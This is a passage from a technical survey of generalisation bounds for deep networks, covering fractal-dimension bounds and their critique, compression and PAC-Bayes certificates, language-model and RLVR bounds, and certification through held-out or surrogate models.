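with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − δ and up to an arbitrarily small addition to the dimension. The bound covers every visited setting of the weights, including the final network. It requires independent examples, a bounded loss that is continuous in the weights and the data, and a technical condition on the coverings.

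The term I, the total mutual information between the training data and the centres, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which their dependence can raise the probability of any event. With n = 50,000, a dimension of 3 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.05 when I = 0 and more than 1 when I = 25,000. I can be infinite, and no known method computes it for a neural network.

### Estimating the dimension from a training run

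A real training run visits finitely many points. As the balls used to cover a finite set shrink, the number needed stops growing once each point has its own ball, so the set has dimension zero. Researchers therefore treat the points as a sample from a continuous path.

Birdal and colleagues estimate the dimension with persistent homology, which records the distances at which clusters of points merge as one links points that are farther and farther apart. These distances are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In a set of dimension D, the total length of the tree on m points typically grows as m^(1−1/D). On a line segment it never exceeds the length of the segment, while in a square it grows as √m. The procedure has three steps:

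1. Save the weights from the last steps of training.
2. Draw random subsets of different sizes m and compute the total length of each tree.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the length against ln m. If its slope is s, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − s), so a slope of 0.75 gives 4.

Dupuis and colleagues used the same procedure with the loss-based distance and 5,000 steps after convergence. This requires computing the loss of every saved network on every training example, although using a random 40% of the examples gave almost the same dimension. For classifiers they computed the distance from the cross-entropy loss, because the error count, which is 0 or 1 on each example, always gives dimension zero. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover these estimates.

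### The 2024 critique

Dupuis and colleagues trained each network with 36 combinations of step size and batch size and compared the dimension with the gap. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). The table shows rank correlations with the gap, where 1 means that the measure ranks the networks in the same order as the gap. The last column uses the ratio of step size to batch size, which involves no geometry.

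| Network and data | Weight distance, original | Loss distance, original | Weight distance, repeat | Loss distance, repeat | Step size ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
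| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

The results of the repeated experiment mostly agree with the original, except for the loss-based dimension for AlexNet, where several runs with large step sizes had a very high dimension but a small generalisation gap. Tan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

On the image datasets, the ratio of step size to batch size predicted the gap better than either dimension did, so step size could be driving both the dimension and the gap. To check, Tan and colleagues fixed the batch size and removed the part of each quantity that the step size predicts. For the fully connected networks, the weight-based dimension then had no significant rank correlation with the gap in 16 of 24 cases, and the loss-based dimension had none in 7 of 24. But 7 of the loss-based dimension's 17 significant correlations, all on the house-price data,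 were negative, meaning that a higher dimension went with a smaller gap.

They also tested whether the dimension and the gap remain dependent once the step size is known. They found no significant dependence in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST and in 4 of 24 on the house-price data.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained networks to memorise random labels and then, starting from those weights, trained them on the true labels. These networks generalised worse than networks trained from an ordinary random start, so their dimension should have been higher. It was higher for AlexNet, but both dimensions were lower for a five-layer MNIST network and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Neither dimension tracked the generalisation gap when the width of a CIFAR-100 network varied.

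None of this contradicts the theorems, which bound the generalisation gap using both the dimension and the term I. Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may dominate the bound in some experiments, in which case the gap can grow while the dimension falls.

### Bounds for finite trajectories

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem that finite sets have dimension zero. They use the total length E of the minimum spanning tree itself, rather than its growth rate. With the loss-based distance and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

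largest gap ≤ 2√(2 ln(1 + 4√n × E)/n) + 2/√n + 3√((I + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where I now measures the dependence between the training data and the whole visited set. The bound holds for every n and needs no weight Lipschitz constant.

The geometry has little effect on the size of the bound. With 50,000 examples and 5,000 visited points, raising E from 1 to its maximum of about 5,000 increases the first term only from 0.033 to 0.050. The network trained on random labels has a gap of about 0.9, so the term I would have to be at least about 7,800 for the bound to hold. Nearly all the difference between true and random labels therefore has to come from I, which nobody can compute.

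E worked better than the loss-based dimension as a score for comparing networks. In 2024 Andreeva and colleagues tested both on vision transformers and graph networks, using a rank correlation that varies one training setting at a time and averages the results. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.81 for E and 0.13 for the dimension. For one of the graph networks, it was 0.70 for E and −0.27 for the dimension. Results were similar for positive magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points in a set. For two points at distance r it is 2/(1 + e^(−r)), which rises from 1 towards 2 as they move apart. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports strong correlations for image generators.

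### Avoiding the information term

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace I with a form of algorithmic stability. Let ρ limit how much the losses across the visited set change, on average over the randomness of training, when one training example changes. For any J that divides n,

expected largest gap ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the visited set on J new examples) + 2Jρ.

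A larger J lowers the first term but raises the second. Tuci and colleagues estimated this bound for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on MNIST. Their eight estimates ranged from 48% to 105%, with six below 100%, while the largest observed gaps were between 5% and 13%.

These figures are not guarantees. ρ is defined over every possible example but was estimated from only 500 held-out ones, so the estimate is probably too low. Even for convex losses, the classical proofs show only that ρ is at most of order T²/n after T steps on n examples. For 500 steps and 50,000 examples that is about 5, whereas the estimates of ρ were below 0.0006. The estimated bounds also used only the number of visited points, not their geometry. The versions of the theorem that use the geometry measure distance between weights, so they again need a weight Lipschitz constant, though only over the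 visited weights.

*Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu, 2022) gives a bound that needs neither *I* nor an estimate of stability. Suppose every SGD step multiplies the distance between any two settings of the weights by at most some c < 1. After enough steps, the weights depend almost entirely on which examples the last T steps used. With n training examples, there are at most n^T possible sequences of examples for those steps, so n^T balls cover everything SGD can reach from then on, however many weights the network has.

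With a weight Lipschitz constant of 1, an allowed region of radius 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 0.38 if each step shrinks distances by 1% (T = 1,146), and about 1.35 if each step shrinks them by only 0.1%. The argument applies directly to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. An extension covers losses made up of several such pieces, and adds an error term for losses that only approximately have this form.

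*Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds up the growth of the generalisation gap over the individual training steps. It replaces the weight Lipschitz constant with the assumption that the gradient of the expected loss is never more than a fixed multiple of the gradient of the training loss. This assumption can fail close to convergence, where the training gradient approaches zero.

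### Training with large steps

Distances between nearby settings of the weights don't always shrink during ordinary training, because large steps can push them apart in the directions where the loss curves most. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz et al., 2026) derives a dimension for this case from how strongly one step stretches or shrinks distances in each direction.

Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the expected logarithms of these stretching factors, each maximised over the set that training settles into. The "sharpness dimension" is the number of λs that can be added in order before the sum would become negative, plus that sum divided by the absolute value of the next λ. For values of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, the first two sum to 0.2, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. The sharpness dimension is an upper bound on the box-counting dimension. The resulting theorem again requires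 a weight Lipschitz constant, and its main version also contains I.

On a three-layer MNIST network with 12,960 weights, the persistent-homology dimensions did not track the generalisation gap under either distance. The sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the gap of the measures tested. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension gave the most consistent positive correlations across three optimisers. The theorem requires training steps that depend smoothly on the weights, which excludes ReLU, although the MNIST networks used it. With 50,000 examples and balls of radius 0.01, the main term of the bound is below 1 only if the dimension is below about 680.

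## Compressing or randomising the network to get a usable number

The bounds based on the weights visited in training contain a term for how strongly those weights depend on the data, and nobody can compute it for an ordinary training run. One can avoid this problem by choosing a code for describing networks, or a probability distribution over their weights, before seeing the data. The bound then depends on how many bits the code needs to describe the trained network, or on how far the network's weights lie from the distribution. But the guarantee covers a compressed network, or one with randomised weights, instead of the network that ordinary training produced.

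### A bound from the size of a file

Suppose a code turns each network it can describe into a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If network h takes up k(h) bits, the values 2^(−k(h)) of all the networks add up to at most 1. A bound follows in three steps:

1. Take a single network chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).
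2. Allow network h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−k(h)). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to this value and solving for t gives t = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).
3. The failure probabilities of all the networks add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code therefore satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This includes whichever network results from training and compression. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network of 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.26. For a million bits the bound is 2.6, which is vacuous. The bound stays below 1 up to about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example. For a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit weights, it is about 15.

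The bound contains no Lipschitz constant or product of norms, because its proof doesn't use how the output responds to changes in the input or the weights. The proof covers attention layers as easily as ReLU layers. Sensitivity affects the bound only indirectly, by limiting how coarsely one can round the weights.

The bound also passes the random-label test, because it becomes vacuous when the labels are random. There are 10^n ways to label n images with ten classes, but at most 2^k networks take up k bits or fewer. A network that fits a typical random labelling of 50,000 images therefore takes about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives 1.07. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, tested whether networks trained on random labels are harder to compress by pruning 56-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Removing half the weights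 had almost no effect on training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With heavier pruning, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

### The PAC-Bayes version

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the code with a prior distribution P over the weights, and the single network with a posterior distribution Q, which training may choose freely. The randomised network draws new weights from Q for every prediction. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use the following form, which holds for all Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

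kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Both errors are averages over Q. KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P, and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the same divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p respectively. The compression bound is nearly a special case of this one, because if P gives a network probability 2^(−k) and Q always returns that network, KL(Q‖P) equals k ln 2.

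The upper limit on the test error is the largest value that satisfies the inequality, found by inverting the bound numerically. A cruder upper limit is the training error plus the square root of half the inequality's right-hand side. With a training error of 2.8% and a right-hand side of 0.094, the cruder limit is 24.5%, while inversion gives 16.1%.

For normal distributions with independent weights, the divergence is a sum over the weights. Let weight i have mean w_i and variance s_i under Q, and mean w_i⁰ and variance λ under P. Then

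KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ_i [ (w_i − w_i⁰)²/λ + s_i/λ − 1 − ln(s_i/λ) ].

The first term accounts for moving a weight, and the other three account for specifying it more precisely than the prior does. Moving a weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5. Reducing its standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8. An unneeded weight can keep its prior mean and variance, which adds nothing, so having many weights doesn't by itself make the bound vacuous.

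The PAC-Bayes proof of the spectral bound uses the same formula, but adds the same small amount of noise to every weight to allow for the worst possible input. Optimising Q instead sets the noise for each weight according to how much that weight can tolerate on the training data.

### From a trained network to a number

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then went through four steps:

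1. **Choose the prior.** They centred P on the random initial weights, so the bound depends on the distance from initialisation. As in earlier bounds, a grid of values let them choose its variance λ after training.
2. **Optimise the posterior.** Starting from the trained weights, gradient descent adjusted every mean and variance to minimise the bound. Because the error count has no useful gradient, they used the logistic loss in its place. Each of the 200,000 steps used a new draw of the noise.
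3. **Estimate the randomised network's training error.** Nobody can compute the average over Q exactly, so they drew 150,000 networks from Q. A further inequality limits the sampling error, with an extra failure probability of 0.01.
4. **Invert the bound.** The result holds with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | KL divergence | Test error, original | Test error, randomised | Bound |
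|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of width 600 | True | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 of width 600 | True | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of width 1,200 | True | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of width 600 | Random | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

In the smallest network, the divergence is only about 0.01 per weight. Using five times as many weights raised the bound by only six percentage points. Still, the bounds are five to six times the randomised networks' actual error, whereas a limit computed from the 10,000 test images would be only about half a percentage point above the measured error.

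Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues improved the second step. Dziugaite and Roy minimised the crude square-root formula, which is loose when the error is small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues derived an alternative that gradient descent can also minimise. Let a be half the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound. Then

test error ≤ (√(training error + a) + √a)².

With a training error of 1% and a = 0.005, the crude formula gives a bound of 8.1%, this one 3.7% and exact inversion 3.1%. With a prior that used no data, the improved method reached a bound of 21.7% on all ten MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 it gave about 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

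### Compressed networks up to ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues got the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. They proved an error bound of 98.6% for SqueezeNet, a small network that others had already compressed to 0.47 MiB. Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%.

To improve on this, they trained another small network, MobileNet, and removed 67% of its weights. They rounded the remaining weights to a short list of values and added random noise to them. The noise shortens the description because, if many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, there's no need to specify which one to use. Adding it reduced the effective size from 452 to 350 KiB. The resulting network got 35% of the training images wrong, and the pruned network got 40% of the validation images wrong. The bound on the error rate was 96.5%, or 89% if a prediction counts as correct when the right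 class is among the top five. Exact inversion is needed here because the crude formula would give about 123%.

On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues kept 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. The compressed network had an effective size of 6.23 KiB, and the generalisation bound was 46%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by building compression into training. They wrote the weights as

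θ = θ_0 + Aw,

where θ_0 is the random initialisation, A a fixed random matrix and w a much shorter vector. Training changes only w. It then rounds the entries of w to a few values, which it also learns, and a variable-length code gives the most common values the fewest bits. The description includes the settings chosen after seeing the data, such as the length of w. A harder task needs a longer w, so the size adapts to the data.

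The table gives the 2022 comparison by Lotfi and colleagues. No prior used the dataset its bound was computed on, but the networks in the last column started from weights trained on another dataset (house numbers for MNIST, ImageNet for the other two).

| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
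| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | – | 93.5% | – |

Networks without compression or added noise have error rates of about 1% on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. The bounds are therefore still several times too large, with the widest gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Heavy compression raises the training error, which is part of the problem. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues estimated that an ImageNet network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 KiB. Lotfi and colleagues came close to that size, with 46.3 KB, but the resulting error bound of 93.5% implies that the compressed network got roughly 73% of its training images wrong.

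The bounds depend on structure in the data. With shuffled labels, they were 100% for every length of w. When Lotfi and colleagues applied the same pixel rearrangement to every image, which destroys local patterns, convolutional networks became harder to compress than fully connected ones and lost their advantage.

They also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set. The bounds were 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.68% and 75.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the noise in SGD may help but isn't necessary to explain why networks generalise. However, their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

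### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its loss is usually the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but compression bounds need one. Lotfi's group solved this in 2024 by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform random guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the maximum is 18.9 bits. Pure guessing gives 15.6 bits, so a useful bound must be lower than that. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the sample size n counts randomly sampled sequences instead of single tokens.

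The 2024 work compressed the model with SubLoRA, which combines the random matrix A with LoRA, a method that limits each change in a weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026, *Bound to Disagree*). The resulting bounds for pre-trained language models were non-vacuous, but the compression made the models substantially worse, according to Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*).

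Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal simplify one hidden layer and leave the weights unchanged. They approximate the layer's output with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild that output from a few active features. If the data activate P of the m available features, there are at most (em/P)^P ways to choose them, so P ln(em/P) replaces k ln 2 in the bound. The bound also includes a term for the difference in loss between the original model and the approximation. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, it became non-vacuous at about 50,000 sequences.

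However, those sequences are held-out data, and both the language model and the autoencoder are fixed before the calculation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a smaller bound. Their bound relates the loss to the number of active features, but it doesn't limit how much the language model overfitted during training.

### Fine-tuning with verifiable rewards

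Much smaller bounds are possible if only the last stage of training has to be encoded. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies training on problems whose answers a program can check. The training starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. Because this model is public, the code needs to contain only the changes made to it.

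The method, published in July 2026, has three stages. First, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a "teacher" with a standard LoRA update. A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher by adjusting just 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the model, 3,984 in total. The final stage rounds each number to one of five values. The student's changes take up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than one kilobyte. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the final student and not on how training found it.

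A language model's answers are random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues write each answer as a fixed function of the problem, the model and random numbers drawn beforehand, so the compression argument also applies to this randomness. With m training problems and r answers per problem, the bound with probability at least 1 − δ is

accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√r) × √((k ln 2 + 2 ln k + ln(3/δ))/(2m)) − √(ln(3/δ)/(2m_0)).

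The last term accounts for measuring the accuracy on a random sample of m_0 = 4,096 problems. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, 64 answers to each and 7,726 bits, the two subtracted terms are about 0.086 and 0.022, so the guarantee is about 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. For translating questions into database queries, with 2.5 million problems, the difference is about 6 points.

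Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the base model. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. An ordinary LoRA update of the same model needed too many bits to give a non-vacuous bound.

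This is the closest compression bounds have come to the accuracy of a useful model. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the same distribution, and it requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. That is hard to ensure for published problem sets, which may have been in the base model's pre-training data.

### Priors trained on part of the data

The smallest published bounds for image classifiers use a prior centred on the weights of a network trained on part of the training set. The bound is computed only on the rest, and the theorem remains valid because the prior doesn't depend on that data.

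Choosing the prior using part of the training data lowered the error bound of Lotfi and colleagues (2022) from 11.6% to 1.4% on MNIST, from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 1.5% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10 in the same way.

Lotfi and colleagues object that these figures do little to explain why networks generalise. If the first part of the data is large, the prior trained on it is already a good classifier and the posterior barely differs from it, so the KL divergence is close to zero. The bound then amounts to testing a network on held-out data. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. Lotfi and colleagues applied this test to a network trained on a small fraction of the data, and the resulting bound matched or beat earlier bounds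 with data-trained priors. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) likewise describes the method on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to an ordinary train–test split, with added complexity.

A bound with a data-trained prior is still a valid guarantee. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also note the practical advantage that the final network can learn from all the data, including the part used to certify it. But the objection does hold if the bound is meant to explain why the network generalises. The bound accounts for the step from the prior to the posterior, but not for why the prior network didn't overfit the first part of the data, where most of the learning took place.

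### Private priors

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, train the prior on the same examples that enter the bound, rather than splitting the data, and add a term for the dependence this creates. To keep this term small, they use differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. At each step, the algorithm caps the length of each example's gradient, sums the capped gradients and adds random noise to the sum.

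With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + I + ln(4√n/δ)) / n.

I is the approximate max-information between the prior and the training data. It closely resembles the dependence term in the bounds for visited weights, but it excludes events with a total probability of up to δ/2. The noise added during training gives a computable upper limit on I. In the strictest form of differential privacy, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The main part of the limit is then nε²/8, which adds ε²/8 to the right-hand side. Private SGD satisfies only a weaker form of privacy, for which Lampert and colleagues prove a similar limit.

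The table gives their results from May 2026. All the networks have random weights.

| Data | Weights | Prior | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | Data-free | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| MNIST | 1.2 million | Private | 14.4% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Data-free | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Private | 53.4% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | Data-free | – | Vacuous |
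| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 million | Private | 64.8% | 75.7% |

For the largest network, the bound is only 11 percentage points above the training error, and it covers the whole learning process without compression or held-out data. The bound is high mainly because the noise makes the network misclassify 65% of its own training images. These bounds are larger than the 11.6% and 58.2% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained by compression. Lampert and colleagues present their results as a way to study how privacy and generalisation are related, and warn against treating them as a guide for practitioners.

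### Does the bound cover the network anyone wanted?

Apart from those for the frozen language models, every number in this section applies to a network with a compressed description, random weights or both. This matters less if people would use the modified network. The fine-tuned language models are usable as they are, and so is a pruned MobileNet with a 40% error rate on ImageNet, at least where memory is scarce. The randomised MNIST networks have about twice the error of the originals, so there is no practical reason to prefer them.

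The bounds in this section don't certify the original network. A bound of 16.1% on the average error of randomly drawn networks implies that at most half of them can have an error above 32.2%, but it doesn't limit the error of any particular network, including the one at the centre of the distribution. As with noise-stability compression, a bound for a compressed network doesn't automatically apply to the original, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether it can.

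Dziugaite and Roy argue that their bounds are evidence about the weights near the original network's. Optimising the posterior moved the weights, but the original solution stayed well within the region that the posterior covers. Ordinary training had therefore found a solution surrounded by many others that work nearly as well, and such a large region can be described imprecisely. With random labels, the optimisation moved the weights considerably. This supports the idea that solutions which generalise tend to lie in such regions, but the bound still isn't a guarantee for the original network. A guarantee would also need a limit on how often the original network and the one the bound covers disagree on new inputs, which Bazinet and colleagues estimate from additional unlabelled examples.

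## Certifying the network as trained

Counting the original network's mistakes on labelled examples not used in training is enough to certify it, without any theory of deep learning. This test is the standard for judging the other methods in this section, which are designed to use fewer such labels or to give more insight into why the network works.

### A held-out test set

Suppose a network gets 5% of 10,000 fresh examples wrong. Training is over, so the network is fixed, and its mistakes on these examples behave like independent coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to this one network, with no need to cover a class of functions. With m held-out examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

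test error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For δ = 0.05 the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so the test error is at most about 6.2%. An exact calculation lowers this limit to 5.4%. It finds the largest error rate at which 500 or fewer mistakes in 10,000 still have at least a 5% chance of occurring. Bazinet and colleagues use this calculation throughout and point out that the same count cannot give a tighter limit.

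Certifying a network this way requires labelled examples that were not used to train it. If CIFAR-10 had no separate test set, holding out 10,000 images would remove a fifth of the training set. Halving the margin of 1.2 points takes four times as many held-out examples. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 test examples replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), which raises the margin to 2.2 points.

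Because the formula depends only on the number of mistakes and the number of examples, it applies equally to a lookup table and does not help explain why one network generalises better than another. For a network trained on random labels, it correctly gives an error bound of about 91%.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler model

Bazinet and colleagues certify a target network through a surrogate, a second model whose own error is easier to bound. If the target misclassifies an input and the surrogate doesn't, the two must disagree on it. Therefore

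test error of target ≤ test error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

The two terms use different data. The bound on the surrogate is computed from labelled training examples by compression, PAC-Bayes or another method. The target may be trained on the same examples, because its complexity doesn't enter the bound. The disagreement term needs inputs that neither model was trained on, but they don't need labels, since the term only compares the two models' predictions. The exact calculation for held-out tests, applied to these inputs, gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

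For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10% of the training set for validation and 20% of the remainder for measuring disagreement. For CIFAR-10, this leaves 36,000 images for training and 9,000 for measuring disagreement. The targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The next table gives the bounds on the targets' error, which hold with probability 0.99 and are averaged over five runs.

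| Surrogate | Bound on the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained on a random subset | Held-out test | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Pre-trained network with a compressed update | Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pre-trained network with random weights | PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Network trained by Pick-To-Learn | Sample compression | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Same architecture, trained on a selected subset | Sample compression | 21.50% | 81.72% |
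| *Measured test error of the target* | | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

Sample compression applies to a model that a fixed procedure can rebuild from k of the n training examples. Its bound uses the logarithm of the number of possible subsets where a compression bound uses code length, and it measures the error on the other n − k examples. With k = 1,000 and n = 36,000, the complexity term is about 26 percentage points. Pick-To-Learn keeps k small by gradually adding the examples that the current model handles worst.

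All these figures are far below the norm-based bounds that Bazinet and colleagues computed for the same targets, which were about 3 million for MNIST and 4 × 10^19 for CIFAR-10, where 1 means 100% error. But the best surrogate is a network of the same architecture whose error was measured on held-out data, so the bound does not depend on its complexity. The pre-trained surrogates are similar. On CIFAR-10, the compressed update was only about 30 bytes and improved the pre-trained network slightly, if at all. As with priors trained on part of the data, most of the learning happened before the part of training that the bound accounts for.

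The disagreement term also makes the bound looser than necessary when the target is better than its surrogate, because an image that only the surrogate gets wrong counts as both an error and a disagreement. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 15%, so the bound would have been at least about 30% even for a perfect target. If the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had been labelled, they could have been used to test the target directly, giving an upper limit of roughly 6.5% on its error. The method is therefore most useful where unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

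For losses other than the error rate, the disagreement term multiplies the difference between the two models' output probabilities by the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This constant depends on the loss function, not the network, but for cross-entropy it is large enough to make the bound vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues therefore measure disagreement in cross-entropy on labelled examples, but one could equally use those examples to test the target directly.

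A loss with a small constant avoids this problem. On Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, they used the Huber loss, which was at most 0.18. They trained the surrogates to imitate two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on the unlabelled reviews. Each surrogate then depends on both datasets, so its description length enters the bound twice. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

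The disagreement term is informative even without a bound on either model. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both language models to four bits and showed that the error rates before and after rounding differed by at most about two percentage points. This guarantee is useful to anyone who wants to replace a network with a compressed copy.

### Dividing up the input space

A bound that needs neither a surrogate nor held-out labels would be more attractive. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, propose one that uses only the training error and the way the training examples are spread over the input space. They divide this space into K regions, chosen without reference to the network or the training set. If n_i of the n training examples fall into region i, the bound on the error rate is

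test error ≤ training error + √(û α ln γ) + g.

Here α and γ are constants chosen in advance, and

- û = γ/(2n) + (γ²/2) × Σ_i (n_i/n)² + γ²√((2/n) ln(2K/δ)), which is smallest when the examples are spread evenly over the regions;
- g = (1 + √2) × √(ln(4K/δ)) × (Σ_i √n_i)/n + 4T ln(4K/δ)/n, which grows with the number T of regions that contain any examples.

Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 published ImageNet classifiers, the largest with 645 million weights. They used 200 regions, with constants that give a stated confidence of 95%. They assigned each image to the region with the nearest centre and chose the centres in three ways: at random among possible images, at random in the feature space of a pre-trained ResNet-18, or by clustering the ImageNet validation images. The table shows three of the networks.

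| Network | Training error | Test error | Random images | Random features | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 45.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-152, newer version | 5.2% | 17.7% | 41.8% | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 30.3% |

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe these bounds as non-vacuous in *Escaping Parameter Space*, but Bazinet and colleagues call them vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues recomputed the bound for their own targets and got 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives about 90% error. Dataset size explains much of the difference, because the added terms shrink as n grows and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Than and Phan themselves found the bound vacuous below roughly 10,000 examples.

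A more serious problem is that the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The terms added to the training error depend on the images and the regions but not on the network. With random images as centres, they come to 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. In the random-label experiment, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet. The images, and therefore the added terms, are essentially the same as before, so the theorem would limit this network's test error to about 42%. Its actual test error is 99.9%, because nobody can predict random labels for new images.

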